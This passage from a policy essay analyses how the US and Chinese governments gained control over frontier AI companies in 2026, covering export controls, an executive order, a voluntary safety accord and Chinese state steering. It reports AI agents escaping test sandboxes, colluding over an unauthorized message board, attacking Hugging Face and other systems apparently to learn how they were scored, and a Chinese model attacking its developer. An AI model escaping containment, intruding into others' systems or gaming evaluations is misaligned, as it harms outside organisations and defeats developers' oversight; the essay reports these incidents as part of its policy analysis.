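On June 26, after two weeks of negotiations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of trusted American organizations. Constantin (2026) reports in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that Fable 5 stayed offline. The more dangerous version returned first, so the government evidently cared about who the users were as well as what the model could do.

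Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocked a Fable 5 user's request, an older model would answer instead. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

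The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to search for security weaknesses itself, help write standards for later models and tell officials about malicious use. Anthropic's own list of commitments also includes expanded access for officials to important new models and their safeguards before release, staff to help with the tests, and substantial computing power for government research.

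Some of this cooperation was not new, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But it made the larger commitments just after the government had kept the company's best product off the market for more than two weeks. A company in that position may volunteer for things that no law requires, which makes voluntary cooperation a less reliable sign of independence.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Trump's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, had expressly declined to create a licensing system, but a cabinet member was now saying the government had approved a commercial model's release. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that this approval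 had no set process. The Cairo Review likewise describes cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision together, and predicts that this will increase pressure for formal rules.

### How much control the government gained

The two disputes involved different levels on the ladder of control.

| Power | Pentagon dispute | Model suspension |
|---|---|---|
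| Visibility | Could test each model before military use | Tested safeguards before launch, but acted on a report from Amazon |
| Release authority | Did not seek it | Barred foreigners from two models for 18 days, which took them offline for everyone |
| Command over use | Demanded all lawful uses and did not get them | Chose which organizations got Mythos 5 back first |
| Custody | Had working copies under contract, then ordered their removal | Gained no new copy |
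| Ownership | Did not seek it | Did not seek it |
| Training | Threatened to use a law that might have reached it | Helped shape a new safeguard, but not the model's training |

The suspension shows that the US government can stop the release of a frontier model within days, even when the developer disagrees and hundreds of millions of people have access to it. It also suggests that the government can require changes to a model's safeguards before allowing it to return. Stein-Perlman's prediction would look much weaker if Anthropic had ignored the directive or moved the models abroad.

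These powers still apply only to a finished product. Anthropic's American employees could keep using Mythos 5 for research and for training its successor, so an intelligence explosion could have started inside the company during those 18 days without breaking the order. Barring foreign employees could slow a laboratory that depended on them, but it is an indirect and unreliable way to stop a training run. The government also did not take the model files. If Anthropic had refused to comply, officials would have had to go to court, prosecute its managers or send agents to its data centers. The dispute did not show whether they were willing to do so.

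During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the military had copies of Claude that the company could not monitor or turn off, so it could in practice have ignored the restrictions. It fought over the contract instead. One explanation is that the Pentagon also wanted future models and needed Anthropic's cooperation to get them.

### One company and one administration

Both disputes were between Anthropic and the Trump administration, which had a particularly bad relationship. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of it. If so, the designations are weak evidence that states take control of AI because they recognize its power, since a president can punish a disfavored company in any industry.

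Hostility was only part of the reason for these orders. The Pentagon required "any lawful use" clauses in all its AI contracts, and Hegseth wanted unrestricted access to Claude because it was useful. He praised its "exquisite capabilities" at the same meeting where he threatened Anthropic. The June suspension is easier to connect to AI's power, since the reported concern was hacking and the government lifted the controls once it had better safeguards and new commitments. Bad relations may still have made officials quicker to act. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration.

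The legal powers also apply to other companies. Any American developer's model can fall under export controls, and every current frontier model is a black box in the sense that worried Rao. If that is enough to make a supplier a security risk, the Pentagon could exclude any of these developers. Competitors' employees seem to have understood this. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit and one supporting the government. One of the briefs supporting Anthropic came from people who work at OpenAI and Google.

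Companies can also learn from the example and give in earlier, which would give the government control with few further orders. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Slashdot, OpenAI executive Katherine Mulligan was asked soon afterward whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the military an AGI, and replied, "No. We control which models we deploy." By July, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, so its case suggests that the government's influence over releases did not depend on the quarrel with Anthropic.

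## US rules for all frontier companies in 2026

The orders to Anthropic applied to a single company, and a government that can stop one developer may still leave another free to start an intelligence explosion. In 2026 the Trump administration tried twice to deal with the frontier companies as a group, through an executive order in June and an accord in September, both voluntary. By autumn the heads of several AI companies were asking for stricter rules than the president wanted to impose.

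### The June executive order

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, which had required developers of powerful models to report their safety tests. Trump's order of June 2, 2026, again arranged for the government to examine new models early, but these reviews are voluntary.

Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026).

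Much of the order the White House eventually published is about defending computers. Agencies must protect government networks, set up a clearinghouse where officials and companies find and fix software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI for hacking. A classified set of hacking tests determines which frontier models the voluntary 30-day access covers. A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development will qualify, and can work with them to choose the trusted partners who get it next.

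The framework is voluntary, but it still gives the government influence. The tests are classified, so a company cannot easily tell which models qualify without asking. Officials also have a say in who uses a model first. But the order gives them no power to extend the 30 days or refuse a release, and a company that ignored the framework would not be violating the order. Companies may have taken the framework more seriously after June 12, when the government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models.

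### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of many AI agents. It meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board that nobody had authorized, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR, an independent evaluator, reported these figures in August 2026 after a brief investigation. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

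The break-in was harder to dismiss as a demonstration of power than Mythos. Anthropic had announced Mythos's abilities itself and chosen who could try them, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without its consent. Officials could see why that mattered without technical training. The break-in also exposed a gap in the June order, which covers models a developer is preparing to share. These agents were still in internal testing, so a rule about releases would not have stopped them.

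Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

OpenAI halted some of its own training before the government did anything comparable. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. From September 20 to October 1 it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a new central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An emergency off switch could contribute to soft nationalization,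 but OpenAI, rather than the government, operates this one.

On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the government's main response. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's answer to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

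### What the companies promised

Despite its name, the accord applies to the frontier models that companies build today and sets no special conditions for AI far beyond human ability, because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. Trump signed a separate executive order that day to make it the government's preferred term, as Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. He had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

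Besides Trump, the signatories were the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, did not sign. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes most of the text, which begins with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This leaves the main decisions with the companies.

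Each company then promises four layers of controls. First, the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The monitoring covers hacking and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also keep its models from entering computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that staff fix any problems. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that managers act.

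The first layer applies during training as well as after release, so the accord covers an earlier stage of development than the June order. But it gives the government no power during training. The company does the monitoring, and nothing in the accord lets an official stop a training run because of what the company finds. The accord's list of risks is open-ended but does not name automated AI research.

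The scheme resembles the way large companies audit their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a committee of directors. Financial audits, however, are backed by federal law, which requires listed companies to publish audited accounts and lets regulators punish false ones.

In the last two clauses, the companies agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards and accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

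### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had made the Pentagon's written case against Anthropic. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

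The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The first is attacks on computers and infrastructure, and the second is the misuse of biology and other technologies with military applications. The third, "model control and accountability", could, if the advisers interpret it broadly, include AI that improves itself.

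In early December the task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments, which correspond to the accord's four layers.

| Layer | Deadline | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by December 31, have minimum standards in place by January 31 | The company's own staff |
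| Internal safety team | Form it by December 31 | The company's own staff |
| Outside audit | Hire an auditor by December 31, with no date for finishing the audit | A firm that the company apparently chooses |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31 | Independent directors |

These demands are modest. A company can meet the December audit deadline by signing a contract, and the board committee only has to "aim" to meet. Yet the first deadlines come at least five months after the Hugging Face break-in. The June order against Anthropic came three days after a release, which suggests that the government acts much faster against one company than when it negotiates with six.

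### Who checks compliance, and what happens on a breach

The outside auditors report to the companies' boards. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. An auditor that depends on a company's fees may also be reluctant to give it bad news. The government could therefore learn less from an audit under the accord than from its own tests under the June order.

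BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* argues that letting officials look at a model is no substitute for independent checks on whether a company keeps its commitments. The accord adds such checks, but they will be hard for outsiders to rely on if only the company sees the results.

The accord sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. He also said that a board would oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not name its members.

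A company that breaks its pledge could still face legal consequences. After the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety pledges from AI companies in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t "Just Voluntary"* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so a company that advertised an independent audit and then interfered with it might be breaking the law. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that make false claims about them, which leaves room for such a case. But Ferguson would have to bring it while serving on the task force that negotiates the pledges, under a president who presents the accord as a success.

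The government took Anthropic's models offline in June, and officials can also threaten to do something similar to a company that embarrasses the president by ignoring its pledge. That threat works only if the company wants to release something and someone in government notices the breach.

A stricter bill, which would have made review mandatory, failed in the Senate on the day of the accord because one senator objected.

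One senator can block a request to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote. One objection is therefore little evidence of how the other 99 senators would have voted. The bill's supporters can still seek an ordinary vote, but they need time on the Senate floor, which the majority leader largely controls.

### Companies that asked for more state power

In 2026, some people running AI projects asked the government for more oversight than it was offering, whereas Stein-Perlman had imagined states taking control of projects that might prefer to stay independent.

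OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework on June 2, the day Trump signed his order. Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that one part of the plan, "reverse federalism", would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. Sam Altman met congressional leaders that week. At the time, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were circulating a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

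The requests became more urgent after the Hugging Face break-in. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees are well placed to notice an intelligence explosion early, and their letter was about the automation of AI research, which the June order does not address.

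In September, Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer, and that work on preventing its risks needed time to catch up. Altman and Musk responded favorably.

Amodei followed this in November with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier companies would have to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, and evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his principles a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one of the principles as a speed limit to prevent full recursive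 self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without much human help.

This proposal would fill the largest gap in the US government's control of AI. A power to block training would apply before a model reached any customer, and resident evaluators could see how much of a company's research was being done by AI. A wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would still allow four to six generations a year, and it would not limit how much better each one was. It would mainly give people time to examine each model before it was used to develop the next one.

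On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Their plan depends on agreement among the companies, so it would give the state less power than Amodei's would. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may run into antitrust law and might need the government's approval.

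Any such limit needs a way to measure AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *p_N* to the *N* words that actually come next in a passage, its perplexity is (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *p_N*)^(−1/*N*). Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, the same as for a random choice among eight words.

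Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures on December 4 and offered to collaborate, but he doubted that the measure would work as a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A government enforcing a perplexity limit might therefore see little change in perplexity while models became much more powerful.

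### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. There is good reason for suspicion, because a company as rich as Anthropic can afford tests, audits and resident evaluators more easily than a new competitor can. Rules that slow everyone down may also preserve the leader's advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the critic Dave Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

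Karpf and Sacks want different remedies. Sacks welcomed an accord that leaves safety to the companies. Karpf thinks that a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment is the worst possible arrangement, and he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the dangers worse. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, or letting Amodei decide how to slow it down.

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated well-considered regulation even when people accused it of hype or regulatory capture, and that it had tried to put prudence before profit. Outsiders cannot verify his motives, but a government veto over risky training would apply first to the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. The waiting period would also make it harder for a leading company to turn a head start of a few months into a permanent one by using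 its best model to develop the next. Even so, the expense of complying could keep smaller companies out.

Industry can also influence a government by keeping its rules weak. If Sacks and other technology leaders persuaded Trump to drop parts of the May order, they affected policy more than Amodei has so far.

### Congress, the FTC and California

Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. A November 2026 article in Reason argued that the bill would criminalize some of today's AI. The bill has not become law. Casar has since said that a priority for the next Congress is a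 narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, which is almost exactly the process that would drive an intelligence explosion.

The FTC has more immediate power, and its subpoenas are compulsory, unlike the accord. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, so a consumer protection case might eventually affect training.

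California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A court could make OpenAI change its practices, but lawsuits of this size often take years. European regulators were also questioning both companies about how they contain their models.

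### Soft nationalization or deliberate restraint

These events could be the early steps of soft nationalization. In January 2025 the federal government was dismantling its AI rules. By December 2026 it had a task force under the head of the intelligence services, classified tests for new models, and a schedule of safety commitments from six companies. The task force includes officials with the power to hurt the companies. Ferguson's FTC was investigating two of them, and Michael's Pentagon had blacklisted one. Executives who meet these officials regularly may agree to requests that they have no legal duty to accept. The accord also allows for the promises to become law.

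The same events could also mean that the government recognized AI's power and chose to leave control with the companies. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) interprets the June order as a sign that the administration saw a need for closer coordination over models with advanced hacking abilities. Trump has said that many people consider AI bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet. Yet he weakened the order before signing it, ruled out licensing and told the companies to police themselves. When the head of a leading company asked for a government veto over risky training, one of Trump's advisers attacked the idea.

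The second explanation better fits the rules that apply to every company. Neither the June order nor the accord gave officials any new power to compel developers. Soft nationalization requires measures that accumulate and eventually bind the companies. The general measures have accumulated, but so far they have not bound the companies.

But it does not explain the orders to individual companies. A government determined to leave AI alone would not have taken Fable 5 offline or asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The administration may prefer to decide case by case. A licensing law would need published standards, time limits and a right of appeal, which would protect companies and officials from each other. Without such a law, the president can restrict a model he is worried about and ignore the rest.

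That discretion can give officials considerable control over releases. It gives them much less control over training, because they have to learn of a problem before they can intervene. They learned about Mythos from Anthropic and about the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards from Amazon's researchers. Neither the June order nor the accord requires a company to tell the government when AI systems take over most of its research.

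Events in the US in 2026 therefore give mixed support to Stein-Perlman's claim that popular appreciation and legible power make state control more likely. Both increased, and the government became more involved, but it declined to take charge of training even when a developer proposed it. This is possibly because Trump sees AI mainly as a source of national wealth and prestige. He has said much less about the danger that a company could use AI to rival the state, a concern that would give him a stronger motive to take control.

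The task force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027. If it recommends compulsory audits whose results go to the government, or official approval for large training runs, the case for gradual escalation will be much stronger. If a company misses its January deadline and nothing happens, the accord will look like a way of leaving the companies in charge.

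## State direction of AI companies in China

China's best AI models come from privately run companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax, which have much less freedom to refuse the government than their American competitors do. Officials influence these companies through regulation, money, infrastructure and the Communist Party, usually without changing who owns them. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering". If officials can also steer decisions about training, the Chinese state could gain the control Stein-Perlman predicted without nationalizing the companies.

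### How the state directs private companies

Officials learn from registration what companies are offering and to whom. A 2023 regulation requires companies to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), jointly with the science ministry, proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies and told companies to start registering exports of them at once. Companies must name the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. The requirement covers sales and licenses of intellectual property, and any change that would put a foreign entity in control of the technology.

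Six days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas (ChinaTechNews, *China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account added that AI companies could carry on with business "as usual" (Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The ministry's notice gives no grounds for refusing a registration, so for now the procedure gives the government more information about releases than power to block them.

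Security reviews are more forceful. Manus, a start-up that became famous in 2025 for its AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore that summer. In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, reports that several ministries opened an investigation less than two weeks later, that in April 2026 the state planning agency's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it, and that in August Manus announced it was independent again. Moving to Singapore did not protect Manus, although MaxRa had suggested that AI companies might protect themselves by choosing where to put their headquarters.

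The government also polices how AI companies handle data. In September the internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Anthropic's Claude, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).

The party's influence is harder to document. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organizations to operate inside them. Party leaders also meet executives directly. In February 2025, Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. Outsiders seldom learn what officials ask for in private. One exception appears in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters article on AsiaOne. In July, Reuters had reported that authorities were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to China's most advanced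 models, including unreleased ones.

Procurement gives the state limited power over AI companies because many of the best Chinese models are free to download. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, put DeepSeek's R1 model on its government network in February 2025, which it could do without buying anything from DeepSeek. Computing power is scarcer. The Cairo Review notes that China's latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services and a national system to monitor and direct computing capacity. The state can also influence which chips companies use. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

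The Chinese state is also connected to AI companies through the firms it owns. China's three main telephone companies, all state-owned, adopted DeepSeek's models in February 2025. The agency that supervises the largest state firms has urged them to invest more in computing and support open-source AI. The state may also become a shareholder in DeepSeek, since a state-backed AI investment fund was reportedly finalizing talks in June 2026 to join the company's first outside funding round (The Wire China, *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty*).

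### Why Beijing may not want a takeover

Because the government has so many ways to influence a company, it has less to gain from owning one. An essay in the Cairo Review argues that the government could also lose a great deal by taking ownership. Leading Chinese developers depend on young engineers, contact with researchers abroad, commercial customers and the freedom to try new designs. Ordering a company to cooperate does not make it inventive. The essay cites a 2025 law promoting the private economy, along with policies on researchers' pay and their movement between companies and institutes, as signs that Beijing understands this. It considers the main risk in China to be gradual "over-steering", in which demands on companies accumulate until they drive away talent and slow research.

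Policy documents are fairly weak evidence for this view, because what officials say they value in ordinary times does not show what they would sacrifice in an emergency. Recent limits on travel are a better test, because they burden the people the government supposedly most wants to keep happy.

China has long restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state firms (Jeong, *China Tightens Control of Key AI and Chip Talent*, 2026). Since early 2026, it has also restricted travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by InternetUA. By late September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips. New national rules that took effect that month allow exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological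 security (The New Indian Express, *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

These limits weaken the argument that a takeover would drive researchers abroad. Researchers who cannot leave have fewer ways to object, though they could still work less hard or change fields. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists might now leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to restrict. The government seems willing to risk losing some future talent to keep the experts it has. It has also begun treating employees of private companies much as it treats employees of state firms, without changing who owns the companies.

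### Exports and open models

The proposed export controls show which technologies officials consider strategic. They would restrict a large model if it used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. 100,000 chips each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second would reach the first threshold in about 29 days. President Biden's 2023 order used the same 10^26 threshold to decide which American developers had to report to the government.

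China's commerce ministry wants to ban companies from exporting some AI technologies, including techniques for generating malicious code. The ban would also cover models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defense, core government work or critical information networks, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

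The controls are much looser for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. Technology that is already public is exempt, and companies could get a nearly automatic license to publish more, according to *Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. But a company would need a license to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers. Publishing a model openly might therefore be easier than installing it for one foreign customer.

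Rong gives the examples of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, which both exceed 2 trillion parameters. The controls would apply to ERNIE 5.0 because Baidu keeps it closed, but the published version of Kimi K3 would be exempt. A government mainly worried about dangerous capabilities would probably control published models and exempt closed ones, since nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it. The rules make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology and companies out of foreign ownership. The ministries also consulted major companies before publishing the draft, according to Phoenix's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026). Companies that compete by giving models away had good reason to ask for the exemption.

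In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the policy might change as Chinese models approached the frontier. Companies have since become more cautious. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax withheld some of its M4 model's abilities from the public version and offers them only to selected Chinese research institutions. In tests, M4 had broken out of an isolated environment and attacked MiniMax's own systems. DeepSeek adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. The companies present these as their own decisions, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials requested them.

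### When Beijing might go further

The Cairo Review names five conditions under which China might consider harder measures. By December 2026 events had come close to some of them.

| Condition | Closest known event |
|---|---|
| A company or model becomes indispensable and resists the state | No leading company has publicly defied an order |
| A serious accident, misuse of AI or political incident | M4 attacked its developer's systems during testing |
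| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten computing power | US chip restrictions continue, without a military crisis |
| American or allied companies cross a dangerous threshold while China depends on private firms with other priorities | Anthropic's Mythos worried Beijing |
| The state loses control of computing through foreign data centers, clouds or investors | Meta's attempt to buy Manus |

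Even then, according to the essay, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, mandatory government access, state control over who gets computing power, limits on foreign access to models, and direct instructions to companies. It would formally take over a company only if those measures failed or the company became both essential and unmanageable.

The Chinese government has already drafted rules for new licenses and discussed limits on foreign access, though most of the five conditions remain unmet. This could mean that the essay's conditions are too strict, or that such measures are routine in China and do not signal a coming takeover. The draft rules support the second interpretation because they offer nearly automatic licenses to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad. Officials who feared losing control of computing power would probably have made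 those licenses harder to get.

China has not announced a unified state project to build AGI. The government supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, but private companies build the country's leading models. A secret project is possible, but to compete at the frontier it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips and many of its best-known researchers. Competitors might notice that those researchers were missing.

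### What Chinese leaders expect from advanced AI

Xi treats AI as both an opportunity and a danger. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, he called for countries to encourage open source but also to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability." Chinese policy has long demanded both development and security, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them for open models. Webster warns against treating Xi's support for open source as a final decision.

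Officials also discuss losing control of AI. The commerce ministry said the export rules were partly meant to keep AI under human control. A 2024 safety framework from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists the risk that AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The Cairo Review finds that Chinese military scholars consider superintelligence a danger, but a longer-term one than autonomous weapons.

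None of these statements contains a prediction that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI. The government's "AI Plus" policy is meant to spread AI through industry, services and science, which is a sensible priority for leaders who expect gradual progress. If Xi expects gradual progress, he has little reason to risk disrupting companies that are catching up with American ones. But his public remarks are only a rough guide to what he expects, because if he privately expected an intelligence explosion, he might not want to alert the United States.

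### China and the United States on the ladder of control

| Power | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Compulsory filing of many public services and registration of some exports | Mostly voluntary testing before release |
| Release authority | Security assessments at home and proposed export licenses | Emergency orders and informal requests to individual companies |
| Command over use | Regulation and private instructions | Chose who could use some new models |
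| Custody | Can download open models, with access to unreleased ones unknown | Holds copies under contract |
| Ownership | Discussed a stake in DeepSeek through a state-backed fund | Owns part of Intel and has discussed stakes in AI companies |
| Training | Influences the supply of chips | No standing power to stop a training run |

China's government can see more of what AI companies are doing than the US government can, and it has more permanent powers over model releases. The United States may be ahead in military use of AI. The Cairo Review reports no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved with the military, whereas the Pentagon and American intelligence agencies have used frontier models on classified work. Secrecy could explain some of that difference.

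Neither the Chinese nor the US government is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run. China's proposed export rules refer to the number of calculations used in training, but they regulate what happens to the technology afterward, so a company could pass 10^26 calculations inside China without needing permission under those rules. If officials recognized that a training run mattered, they could probably still stop it with a private instruction or by withholding computing power. A Chinese company would find it much harder to challenge them in court than Anthropic did to challenge the US government.

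American companies also remain ahead, as AsiaOne notes, partly because US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips. Even if Beijing completely controlled Chinese companies, it could not decide whether an American company started an intelligence explosion. But that control would make the prediction more likely to come true through rival states, each controlling its own industry.

Disputes between the government and AI companies are easier for outsiders to follow in the United States than in China. Anthropic published its objections to the June order, and its lawsuits made officials' emails and memos public, although the government's tests of new models remain secret. China's general rules are public, but reports of how officials apply them to a particular company usually come from anonymous sources or state-linked media. Observers abroad cannot distinguish a Chinese company that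 quietly obeys an unwelcome order from one that never received an order.

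## Control by groups of states

Neither the US nor the Chinese government can decide what the other country's companies train. To control all frontier AI, states will have to share power or restrain one another. They could enforce common rules on companies, run an AI project jointly, or threaten to stop any rival that gets too far ahead. The best-known attempt at joint control of a powerful technology came in 1946, when only the US had the atomic bomb.

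### The Baruch Plan

On June 14, 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. The United States would share its technical knowledge, stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only once the controls were working. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and the permanent members of the UN Security Council could not use their vetoes to escape it.

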